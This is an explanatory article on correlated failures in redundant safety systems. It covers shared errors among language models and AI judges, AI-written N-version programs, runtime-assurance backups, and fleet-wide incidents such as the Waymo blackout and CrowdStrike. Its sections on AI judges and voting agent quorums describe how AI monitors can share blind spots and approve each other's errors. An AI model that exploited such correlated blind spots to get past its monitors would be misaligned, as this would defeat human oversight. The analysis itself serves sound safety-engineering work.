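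When models can give more than two answers, engineers should also check whether they give the same wrong one. Suppose two detectors each attribute a missed failure to one of three harmless causes, such as sensor drift. If they picked at random, they would agree on about 7 of the 20 failures they both missed. If they agree on 15, a supervisor that treats agreement as confirmation will accept the wrong explanation in those 15 cases.

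Tieman and Markou combine both checks in one measure in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, a September 2026 preprint. They divide the number of cases where both models give the same wrong answer by the number where at least one is wrong. For the detectors, this ratio is 15/70, or 0.21. Chance alone would give (2/88) × (1/3), or about 0.008. They then rescale the excess so that 0 means chance and 1 means complete agreement, which leaves the detectors' score at 0.21.

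The reactor's detectors are unusually easy to test because they are wrong so often. If each missed only 1 case in 100 and the errors were independent, both would miss the same case about once in 10,000. If n independent trials produce no joint failures, the true joint failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A thousand cases without a joint failure would therefore show only that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000, and showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000. The cases must also resemble real demands, including the difficult ones, or the result will apply only to the simulator.

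### Language models often make the same mistakes

Researchers have tested for shared errors most thoroughly in language models because they can easily give hundreds of models the same questions. Most of the results are in preprints, but two of the main studies, one by Kim and colleagues and the other by Goel and colleagues, appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Among 349 models tested on another 12,032 questions, pairs that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors.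 More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers controlled for company, architecture and size.

Models can also be related in ways that aren't publicly known. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on more than 99.8% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended error consistency to account for which wrong answers models give and how confident they are. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with similarly accurate ones from other developers. Mistakes were more similar among the more capable models.

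Researchers also tested whether AI judges, models that grade other models' answers, favour models like themselves. Nine judges graded 39 models without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One large Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model right 67% of the time, although the Llama scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% versus 41%). An AI supervisor that reviews another model's proposed actions could have the same bias and tend to approve errors it would have made itself.

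Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, a preprint, tested newer models as judges that pick the better of two answers. Their measure of a group's value is its effective number of judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The table gives their results on the same 400 pairs of answers.

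| Judges | Number | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five small models | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three judges from different companies shared errors 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, and their majority vote was hardly more accurate than a single judge. Mixing strong and weak models gave the most independent evidence, but the mixed group's vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three strongest models. Weak models make different mistakes from strong ones partly because they make many more mistakes.

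Part of the high correlation among strong models could come from errors in the answer key. Suppose the key is wrong for 3% of cases and three judges otherwise err independently 5% of the time. Each would score about 92%, and their apparent errors would correlate at about 0.33, because all three would usually be marked wrong together when the key is wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels barely changed the correlation among their weaker judges, but those judges err so often that a few bad labels have little effect. Explaining a correlation of 0.56 would take a larger share of bad labels, so the strong models probably share many real errors, though it is not yet known why.

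Several smaller preprints from 2026 also suggest that AI models' errors overlap. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. These are older models, and some of the correlation reflects events that nobody expected.

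*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) compares ways of adding a second check to an LLM judge. Using an auditor from another model family did not reduce the errors it shared with the original judge. The arrangement whose errors overlapped least with the judge's produced the largest gain, 10 points, and the one whose errors overlapped most produced the smallest, 3 points. The comparison covers only six arrangements, but it supports measuring overlap directly instead of inferring it from who made the models.

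### Does measured diversity predict shared failure?

Testing every pair of models on every task takes a lot of work, so a quicker measure of diversity would be useful. Tieman and Markou tried to predict shared errors from the way models write. For each of 100 open-ended prompts, they collected 50 answers from each of 38 models, then compressed the answers in pairs, much as a zip program compresses files. Two texts that share many patterns take up less space when compressed together. To remove the effect of using similar characters, they repeated the calculation on scrambled answers and subtracted the similarity that this explained.

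The researchers then tested the same models on ten separate sets of questions. In every set, pairs of models whose writing differed more shared fewer errors, after adjustment for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The rank correlation between difference in writing and shared errors averaged −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12). On the scale where 0 is chance, shared failure fell from 0.167 in the group of pairs with the most similar writing to 0.086 in the group with the most distinct. Differences in the answers' meaning alone predicted almost none of the shared failure.

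The relationship is real but weak. A correlation of −0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the rankings, so a designer couldn't safely use it to declare two models independent, though it might help them choose which pairs to test properly. The study covered only pairs and didn't check whether choosing more distinct models makes a voting group more reliable.

### Agents that vote on the same faulty evidence

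Even two models with completely different weaknesses can fail together if they receive the same false information. The preprint *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) considers AI agents that vote on whether to approve a risky action. In one example, an agent proposes deleting a database copy. The monitoring service reports no active queries when three are running, so every reviewer that relies on the service has good reason to approve the deletion.

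One remedy starts with counting how many separate faults it would take to mislead the required number of reviewers. If two of three must approve and all three read the same monitoring service, one fault in that service is enough. Adding two more reviewers while still requiring only two approvals can't raise that number, and it gives bad evidence more chances to get two approvals.

He and Yu simulated the vote with a fault in one source of evidence.

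| Reviewers | Unsafe approvals if two of three must approve | Unsafe approvals if all three must approve |
|---|---|---|
| One model, shared evidence | 97.3% | 74.4% |
| Three models, shared evidence | 96.8% | 72.7% |
| One model, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Three models, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% |

The researchers simulated the reviewers as random draws with preset error rates, without using any language models, and the comparison left out faults common to all copies of one model. The table therefore can't show that using different models is useless. One real model might flag zero queries as odd for a busy database, while another might not. He and Yu wrote 120 tasks for testing real models but report no results from them.

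The arithmetic is still right, and it applies to the reactor. Suppose three models share a thermometer, and each misses a cooling failure 94% of the time when the thermometer sticks. At least two of them will then miss it 99% of the time. If each model has its own thermometer, one stuck reading misleads only one model, and the other two can outvote it. Separate evidence also makes the fault easier to notice. In the simulation, reviewers disagreed 26% of the time with shared evidence and 91% of the time with separate evidence, and that disagreement would have given a person or a diagnostic program a reason to check the source.

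### Repeating the Knight-Leveson experiment with AI programmers

AI models also write conventional safety software, so their shared mistakes can reach a system that contains no AI. In the preprint *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the Knight-Leveson experiment with AI programmers instead of students, using the same missile-interception specification, the same kind of acceptance test and a million random inputs.

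Researchers combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 attempts, of which 48 passed all 200 acceptance tests. In the main test, 27 of these 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if they had failed independently.

The ratio of 3.7 probably understates the problem. One very poor program failed 10,469 times and accounts for about 85 of the 115 expected overlaps. Within each programming language, joint failures were between 17 and 155 times as common as they would be if the programs failed independently.

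The most common mistake was in calculating the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several coding tools. Among pairs of programs from different tools, there were 158 in which both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

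Ron and colleagues then simulated a majority vote for every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed. They take this as strong evidence that the method is useful.

The averages make voting look better than it is, because one poor program caused more than half of all single-program failures. Without that program, the single-program average would have been about 173 failures. The groups of three that failed averaged about 416 failures, and the worst had 419, so voting removed nearly every isolated mistake but not the circle mistake that programs shared. A designer who picks three programs has roughly a one in three chance of getting a group that still fails, and 200 acceptance tests wouldn't identify those groups.

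In a 2026 preprint, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues tested twelve models on 224 problems covering a wider range of tasks. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would give, and voting among five achieved 44%. When all the programs came from one model, the figure was below 30%.

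Both studies support using several AI-written versions where failures are cheap. Neither justifies multiplying their failure probabilities together in a safety calculation.

### How far this applies to plants and vehicles

Similar effects probably occur in plants and vehicles, but their sizes may differ. Models trained on similar data are likely to share gaps whether they process text or temperature readings, and Li and colleagues found correlated errors in image and numerical models too. Designers should therefore assume that two learned detectors share faults until tests show otherwise.

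The numbers are harder to transfer because the models in these studies are wrong so much more often than safety equipment can be. A judge that errs 8% of the time can't share errors with an equally accurate judge more than 12.5 times as often as chance. For detectors that each miss 1 demand in 100, the ratio could reach 100. If their error correlation stayed at 0.56, the pair would miss

0.01² + 0.56 × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.0056

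of all demands, which is more than half as many as one detector. When failures are this rare, the correlation is almost the same thing as the beta factor, and 0.56 would be far above the values that analysts use for ordinary control equipment. Nobody has shown that the correlation does stay the same as models become more reliable. It might fall as developers remove shared mistakes, or rise if only the hardest cases remain.

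Two language models answering a question usually get the same text, but a plant's designer can have its detectors measure different quantities, such as temperature and coolant flow. The question-answering studies hardly test this kind of diversity, so they may make the prospects for plants look worse than they are. But plants have less data for training and testing, which makes shared gaps more likely and harder to find.

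### A simple limit that can overrule the model

Designers usually put something simpler in charge of the learned component. In this approach, called runtime assurance, a monitor watches a complex controller while it operates and switches to a trusted backup before the controller can cause harm. Lui Sha, a computer scientist who helped develop the best-known version, the Simplex architecture, described it in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* in 2001. His examples include the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated flight controller and a second one based on the older, well-understood control laws of the 747. The F-16's ground-collision avoidance system works similarly, with a pilot in place of the complex controller.

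The Simplex architecture has a complex controller, a simple backup and a switch that decides which one is in charge. The switch depends on knowing the recoverable region R, which is the set of states from which the backup can always keep the system safe. At each check, the system works through these steps:

1. The sensors measure the current state x.
2. The complex controller proposes a command u.
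3. The switch calculates every state that the system could reach before the next check if it followed that command.
4. If all those states are inside R, the command goes through. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

If T is the time until the next check, the condition for letting the command through is

Reach(x, u, T) ⊆ R

A system that starts in R is still in R at the next check, whichever controller was in charge, and by the same argument at every check after that. The proof needs no assumption about the complex controller, which can therefore be a neural network that nobody understands. Engineers have to verify only the backup, the switch and the calculation of R. The switch should return control to the complex controller only when the system is well inside R, since otherwise the two controllers might alternate rapidly near the edge.

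On the reactor, a learned controller might adjust the feed and the coolant to get more product from each batch, while fixed logic opens the quench valve above a temperature limit. Suppose that the reactor normally runs at 150 °C and becomes dangerous at 180 °C. After a loss of cooling, it heats up by at most 2.5 °C a minute. The limit must leave room for everything that happens between a high reading and the quench taking effect:

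- The cold liquid takes time to work, which allows another 5 °C.
- The valve takes half a minute to open, which allows 1.25 °C.
- The logic checks once a second, which allows 0.04 °C.
- The thermometer may read 2 °C too low.

The highest safe limit is 180 − 5 − 1.25 − 0.04 − 2, or about 171.7 °C. Setting the limit at 171 °C leaves the learned controller a working range of about 20 degrees, and as long as the assumptions hold, none of its mistakes can push the reactor past 180 °C.

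The limit only has to be right about when the model has no margin left; it doesn't have to diagnose failures better than the model does. Ghanem makes a related argument for software, that fixed analysis tools and formal proofs can provide a check that doesn't share a learned model's blind spots for the kinds of fault they cover.

### When the backup fails too

The guarantee assumes that the switch has accurate information about the system's state. If the learned controller and the quench logic use the same thermometer and it sticks at 150 °C, the logic will keep the valve shut while the reactor overheats. Suppose a learned detector and a fixed limit each miss 1 demand in 100, and half of those misses come from a shared thermometer. Both then fail on about 0.005 + 0.005², or roughly 1 demand in 200, which is only twice as good as one alone. With separate sensors and no other shared faults,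 both would fail on 1 demand in 10,000, so adding a second thermometer improves reliability far more here than adding a second model.

The limit can also be wrong. If the plant adopts a new recipe that heats up by 10 °C a minute, the temperature rises by 5 °C instead of 1.25 °C in the half minute the valve takes. A thermometer that reads 2 °C low lets the reactor reach 173 °C before it trips, and the temperature then peaks at about 183 °C. The reactor is in danger even though all the equipment has worked as specified. The calculation depends on the engineers' knowledge of the process, so someone has to repeat it whenever the recipe, the feedstock or the valve changes. A larger margin protects against some of these errors but causes more unnecessary quenches.

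The backup must work from whatever state the plant is in when it takes over. It may have run for only a few minutes in ten years. A learned controller can also bring the plant to combinations of temperature, pressure and feed that no human operator would have chosen, and the backup may be unable to recover from some of these if the engineers calculated R for ordinary operation. The switch is also a single point of failure unless it is redundant or defaults to the backup when it fails.

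Runtime assurance is much harder to apply to perception than to control. A simple rule for a car is that it must always be able to stop within the clear distance ahead, and the backup could enforce this by braking whenever that distance falls close to the car's stopping distance. But if the backup gets the clear distance from the same camera model that failed to detect a cyclist, it will treat the road as empty and won't brake. A separate radar would help with some objects, but it would also detect harmless ones and cause more false braking.

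## Finding dependencies shared across a fleet or network

A stuck thermometer can defeat two protections on one reactor. If a company runs a hundred such reactors, their thermometers may come from the same batch, their trip limits from the same spreadsheet and their software updates from the same server. One mistake could then disable the quench at every site, even if each site had passed its own reliability review. A beta factor doesn't cover this, because it describes only failures shared by the channels of one protection.

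Shared dependencies also change the effects of spurious trips. If each of a hundred reactors averages 0.1 spurious quenches a year, the fleet averages ten a year. If these happen one at a time, the company loses one batch each time. If they all share one cause, the company might see none for ten years and then quench all hundred reactors in one afternoon. The average is the same, but the expected-harm formula no longer works, because it assumes that a hundred quenches do a hundred times the harm of one. A hundred at once could also use up the stock of quench liquid, overwhelm the few specialists who know how to restart a reactor, and leave customers with nothing to buy.

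### A procedure for finding them

The search needs little more than a spreadsheet and people who know the sites.

1. List every automated response in the fleet. For each one, write down what it relies on for power, communications, sensors, settings, software updates and human helpers. Name the particular thing, such as a certain substation, rather than "mains power".
2. Trace each entry back to its own suppliers. Two telephone networks may run through the same cable, for example. Include the backups.
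3. Re-sort the list by entry, so that each shared item has a list of the responses that rely on it.
4. Suppose that each shared item is lost or wrong. Count the responses that could no longer act, then count the responses that would all act together.
5. Ask who or what would have to cope with the result, and whether the recovery needs the very thing that has failed.

For the hundred reactors, part of the result might look like this.

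| Shared item | How it could disable many responses | How it could fire many together |
|---|---|---|
| Power: one substation feeds 20 sites | Alarms and screens go dark | Fail-safe quench valves open at all 20 |
| Communications: one link to a monitoring centre | Remote experts can't see the plants | Sites that trip on lost contact all trip |
| Sensors: thermometers from one batch | They drift low and hide overheating | They drift high and pass the limit |
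| Settings: one trip limit copied everywhere | It is too high for a new recipe | It is too low for a heatwave |
| Software updates: one server | A bug stops the trip logic | A bug misreads normal temperatures |
| Human helpers: one specialist on call | The specialist can't take 20 calls at once | Sites that quench when nobody answers all quench |

Equipment drawings show the first three kinds of item fairly well. Settings, updates and helpers are easier to miss because they usually belong to other departments. Helpers are especially easy to miss, since a person who answers every call on an ordinary day doesn't look like a weak point.

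An outside event can also strain several shared items without breaking any of them. This caused trouble for a robotaxi fleet in San Francisco in December 2025, even though its cars mostly recognised the problem in front of them and its helpers kept working.

### The Waymo blackout of 20 December 2025

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported in a filing to the state regulator that 829 of its driverless cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm (Waymo, 2026).

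A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes it also asks a remote helper to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. Helpers advise the car rather than steer it, and its software can accept or reject their advice. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that it introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

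For the first few hours they seemed to work again, and over the day the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above normal and the helpers fell behind. Some cars waited at the intersections, which made the traffic worse. Waymo hasn't fully explained the timing. The sun set just before five, so one guess is that darkness made the cars less sure of what they saw.

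Waymo began recalling some cars at about 3 pm because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5:55 pm, it suspended its service and started parking the cars or calling them back to the depot. The blackout had therefore affected the fleet through both the traffic lights and the depots.

SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the city's transport agency filed for the emergency services as well, describes three cases in which Waymo cars got in the way of the fire department:

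- At 2:20 pm, the first crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo blocking traffic and had to move it to let other units in.
- An ambulance that set out at 5:14 pm met a disabled Waymo and arrived 40 minutes late.
- A unit on its way to a fire that crews had been sent to at 5:32 pm couldn't get past a Waymo on Grant Avenue. A dispatcher rang the company at 5:43 and was still on hold at 5:53.

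The backlog can't have caused the substation case, which happened more than two hours before the surge in requests. Waymo cars also blocked seven of the city's public transport vehicles, delaying one of them by 41 minutes.

The city had a hotline for getting cars moved, but it failed at the same time. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold, during a day with about 40% more emergency calls than usual. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor ended up texting Waymo's co-chief executive about the car on Grant Avenue, according to a San Francisco Chronicle article in Mass Transit's *CA* (2026). SFCTA, the county's transport planning authority, reports that Waymo blamed the same surge in requests for its slow responses to both the cars and the hotline.

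There had been a warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

The city concedes that its records don't cleanly separate harm caused by the cars from harm caused by the blackout. It counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six the previous Saturday, but some increase was likely whatever the cars did, because a third of the city was without power. The city thinks 42 is an undercount because its staff were busy with other things.

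### Were there 1,600 stoppages or 1,600 cars?

SFCTA's summary of a hearing that city supervisors held on 2 March 2026 incorrectly states that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalled. Bilal Mahmood, the supervisor who called the hearing, cited 1,593 stoppages, according to The Voice of San Francisco, and a Waymo spokesperson told the same outlet that just over 800 cars had entered the area. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) also describes the hearing figure as a count of stoppages, each lasting at least two minutes. The official minutes, San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Land Use and Transportation Committee Meeting Minutes* (2026), list the speakers but give no number.

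Mahmood's figure came from Waymo's filing, which counts "stoppage events", in which a car stands still for at least 120 seconds and can't proceed without outside help. There were 1,593 events among at most 829 cars, or about two per car if every car stopped. Some cars must have stopped more than once, and others may never have stopped.

More than 96% of the stoppages ended with the car driving on by itself, and Waymo retrieved the rest by hand. That leaves at most 63 retrievals, and SFCTA reports at least 63, so the number is probably 63. Some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved, while the city had records of at least four.

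Waymo points out that the 1,593 stops include some for ordinary congestion and other drivers' behaviour, not just for dark traffic lights, and that nobody can tell whether a car needed help without reviewing each case. The number and timing of stops that blocked a lane would be more useful, but Waymo has kept such details confidential. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports that the company at first refused to give even the total, calling it a trade secret.

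### What Waymo changed

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out. Wang quotes a Waymo product director saying that in a regionwide outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights. The company also told the hearing that it had given its hotline staff more training and set up a triage system for urgent problems.

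Marking a region addresses the cause by removing most of the requests. It also adds a shared dependency. Someone has to notice the outage and mark the right area, and the message has to reach the cars. If a car in a marked area mistakes a working light for a dark one, perhaps because of glare, it may no longer have a person to check with.

In May, state regulators asked Waymo for its procedures during major disruptions, and on 14 August they approved a large expansion of its service. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records an objection from San Diego's transit agency, which feared that stalled cars would block its trams and cited the blackout. The commission's staff ruled that driving safety is a matter for the Department of Motor Vehicles. Their own review covered whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met the rules,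 so the approval is little evidence that the fleet would cope with another blackout.

Philip Koopman, the automated-vehicle expert who reconstructed the Cruise crash, told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right for the evening backlog. It was sensible for each car to wait for an answer, but the backlog formed because hundreds of cars depended on the same small group of people.

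### How 40 helpers can stop 800 cars

To see how quickly this happens, suppose that 800 cars are driving in a blackout. Each car drives for 5 minutes before it needs help, and each of 40 helpers takes 1 minute to handle a request. Let R be the average time in minutes between a car's request and its answer.

Each car makes one request every 5 + R minutes. The helpers are always busy, so they finish 40 requests a minute. The number of cars equals the rate at which requests finish multiplied by the time each car takes to come round again (a relationship known as Little's law):

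800 = 40 × (5 + R)

This gives R = 15 minutes. At any moment, 40 × 15 = 600 cars are standing still and only 200 are driving.

Avoiding the wait takes far more helpers. Without a queue, each car would send a request every 6 minutes, spending 5 minutes driving and 1 getting an answer. The 800 cars would then send about 133 requests a minute, which need about 133 helpers because each answer takes a minute. On an ordinary day, if each car asks once an hour, about 13 helpers are enough. Both figures are minimums, because real requests arrive in bunches.

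With 40 helpers, the fleet has three times the staff it needs on an ordinary day. The next table shows what happens as the cars need help more often.

| Driving time between requests | Time to get an answer | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 1 minute | 13 |
| 19 minutes | 1 minute | 40 |
| 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 200 |
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 400 |
| 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 600 |

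Requests can become about three times as frequent without anyone waiting longer, but if they then double, half the fleet stops. A small outage would therefore give little warning of the effects of a large one, which fits Waymo's experience that the confirmations had worked before.

The example is more favorable than reality in some ways. It has one helper for every 20 cars, whereas Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 helpers on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If each request took a minute, those 70 could answer each car about once every 43 minutes. The example also leaves out the jams that stopped cars create, which confuse other cars and trigger more requests for help.

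The order in which helpers answer requests also matters. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. Helping a boxed-in car achieves nothing until someone frees the car in front. Smith suspects, from what he has seen elsewhere in the industry, that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than the shortage of helpers alone.

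### Protection settings that respond to the same disturbance

In the Waymo blackout, many machines asked for help at once. Electricity networks have a related problem when many machines protect themselves at once.

On 10 July 2024, a surge arrester failed on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres. The line's automatic switches tried several times to restore it, causing six short voltage dips in 82 seconds. About 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand then switched from the grid to backup power, although no utility had disconnected it. In its incident review, NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, traced the switch to backup systems that count voltage dips. After three dips within a minute, a typical system moves to its own supply and stays there until someone reconnects it to the grid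 by hand.

That is a reasonable setting for one building, because repeated dips suggest that the supply is about to fail. Across dozens of buildings, the same setting turned a fault on one line into a sudden loss of demand about as large as a big power station's output. Frequency and voltage rose, and operators had to bring the voltage back down. The switches that kept trying to restore the line were also automatic, and their attempts caused the dips that the data centres were counting. A review of either design alone would probably have found nothing wrong.

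The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was much worse, because the disconnections caused more disconnections. Voltage was rising, and protective equipment disconnected generators to prevent damage. Some of those generators had been helping to hold the voltage down, so losing them pushed it higher and more generators reached their limits. Most of the cascade took less than half a minute.

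ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, blames the blackout on a combination of causes in its final report, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and differences in how well equipment could stabilise the grid. Similar protection settings therefore explain only part of the blackout. The failure could spread even without identical settings, because once the most sensitive generators had disconnected, the rising voltage reached the limits of the others.

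### One update sent everywhere

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers running its security software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, including some at airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes.

According to CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, the new detection rules referred to 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20, so it tried to read memory it shouldn't have and crashed the whole computer. A checking tool had passed the file containing the rules. CrowdStrike let customers delay new versions of the program, but it sent this kind of detection content to everyone at once to protect them quickly against new attacks.

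Withdrawing the file helped only the machines that hadn't yet crashed. Many of the others crashed again each time they restarted, before they could download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Anyone following step 5 of the procedure would have come across this problem, since the correction depended on the computers that the update had disabled.

### Backups that take healthy equipment away or spread the fault

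Automatic failover uses a test to identify broken equipment and moves work away from it, but a shared fault can make healthy equipment fail that test.

On 20 October 2025, an automation error at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud computing company, left one of its main databases in Virginia without a working internet address. After engineers fixed that, network settings were slow to reach newly started servers, and health checks failed on working servers. According to Amazon's account, the checks kept alternating between failure and success, so the system repeatedly removed capacity and put it back. In some cases, failover took healthy capacity out of service. Engineers reduced the problem by switching off automatic failover.

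A backup can also spread a failure. On 13 November 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered a nationwide ground stop after trouble in the network that links its radio and radar sites. A contractor's technician in Arkansas had been installing a new device on a fibre line that he did not know was faulty. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports the preliminary finding that his configuration set off a cascade over the backup copper line and flooded the network with messages. The instability affected 17 of 22 en-route control centres, according to MeriTalk, though some radio and radar kept working. The failure did not involve AI, and people rather than an automatic system decided to stop the flights.

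### What the remedies cost

Staggered settings stop machines from all responding at once. If the Virginia data centres had left the grid in four equal groups a short time apart, the grid would have lost about 375 megawatts at a time instead of 1,500, and operators would have had longer to adjust. But the last group would have endured more voltage dips, and its owners might reasonably object to the extra risk. Owners can more easily agree to return to the grid at staggered times, because a data centre can usually wait a little longer on backup power.

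The highest safe limit for the reactors is about 171 °C, so staggering the limits would mean lowering them at some sites, causing more spurious quenches there. Staggering would also have helped little in Spain, because if early trips make conditions worse for the remaining machines, spreading out the limits may only determine the order in which they trip. Machines that stay connected through a wider range of voltages, or that help control voltage, would help more, but both options cost money and may increase wear on the equipment.

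AWS chose a related remedy, a cap on how much capacity its load balancers can remove when health checks fail. If most of the equipment really is broken, the cap will keep some of the broken equipment in service for longer, which is acceptable for a website. The reactors should not have such a cap, because it would hold back a quench at one site when several others had already quenched.

Staged updates go to a few machines first, then to more if nothing goes wrong. A first stage of 1% would have limited the CrowdStrike failure to roughly 85,000 machines, if someone had noticed it before the next stage. Staging delays the update, which matters when it fixes a vulnerability that attackers are already using. CrowdStrike has since adopted staged releases for this kind of content and given customers more control over when they receive it.

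A first stage finds only the faults that show up quickly. Suppose the reactor company tries new trip software at one site for a month. That site loses its cooling 0.2 times a year, so the chance of a real demand on the software during the trial is about 1 in 60. The trial could reveal that the software crashes every week, but probably not that it fails to respond to a slow rise in temperature.

Staging also leaves old and new equipment in use together, sometimes for years. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's network, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. It had installed 400 upgraded routers, but only 69 were operational. Replacing everything at once would have avoided the mixture but could have put one bad configuration everywhere. Staging is still probably the better choice, but the combinations of old and new equipment need testing.

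Reserve staff cost the most. In the queue example, going from 40 helpers to 133 means 93 more people on duty who have nothing to do on most days. Filling one post around the clock takes about five employees, so the company would need to hire more than 450. Keeping people on call at home would be cheaper, but hundreds of cars could stop before they log in. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), automation researcher Missy Cummings said the federal government should make sure there are backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Cities or companies could share a reserve to spread the cost, as long as they don't all need it on the same day.

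The location of the helpers matters too. About half of Waymo's helpers work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). At the hearing, Mahmood asked how the company could justify relying on people in the Philippines in an emergency. Distance is an advantage for this risk, since a blackout in San Francisco can't cut their power. The drawbacks are a longer communications link and less local knowledge. The team that deals with collisions and the police is based only in the US, so the Philippine staff may not be able to relieve a busy hotline.

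A local fallback is a rule that each machine can follow without outside help. In the queue example, suppose a car waits at most 2 minutes for an answer and then treats the dark light as a four-way stop. Each car now asks for help at least once every 7 minutes. Together the cars make about 114 requests a minute, and the helpers can answer 40 of them. At most about 230 cars are standing still at any moment, instead of 600, with no extra staff.

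About two-thirds of those crossings then go ahead without a human check, in conditions unusual enough to have triggered a request for one. How much that matters depends on how often the helpers would have told a car to stay put. If they approve nearly every request, the fallback adds little risk. If they stop 1 car in 100, the fallback lets through about 45 bad decisions an hour across the fleet, some of which could end in a crash. Waymo has years of these answers, and publishing the share of requests its helpers refused would do a lot to settle the question.

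A fallback can also move the car out of traffic instead of across the intersection. Smith has argued for some years that the industry's definition of a minimal risk condition should set a minimum standard for what counts as one. A car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably shouldn't be classed as able to drive without human help. But pulling over requires free space and an accurate picture of the surroundings, and the Cruise crash showed how dangerous it can be when that picture is wrong.

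For a fleet like Waymo's, local fallback looks like the best first investment. It limits how long each car stands still without requiring extra staff, and unlike a reserve of staff, it would still have worked if the blackout had also taken down the mobile network. A smaller reserve could then concentrate on the cars blocking an ambulance.

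## Showing operators what the automation did and why

When a robotaxi stops waiting for its remote helper and crosses a dark intersection by itself, it keeps traffic moving, but the helper may then have to work out what the car did and whether to stop it. The reactor's operator has the same problem when the quench valve opens without the operator's command, and may have only a minute to decide whether to leave the quench alone, assist it or intervene.

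### What an operator needs to know

An operator who wants to make that decision well needs to know five things:

- that the system has acted, and which equipment it moved
- what evidence triggered the action
- what the system will do next, and when
- whether the action is working
- how to stop it, and what would happen then

An alarm reading "QUENCH VALVE OPEN" doesn't show why the automation acted, and it may not even show what the automation did. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel went out when the signal to close the valve was sent, whether or not the valve had closed, so the operators believed for more than two hours that it had.

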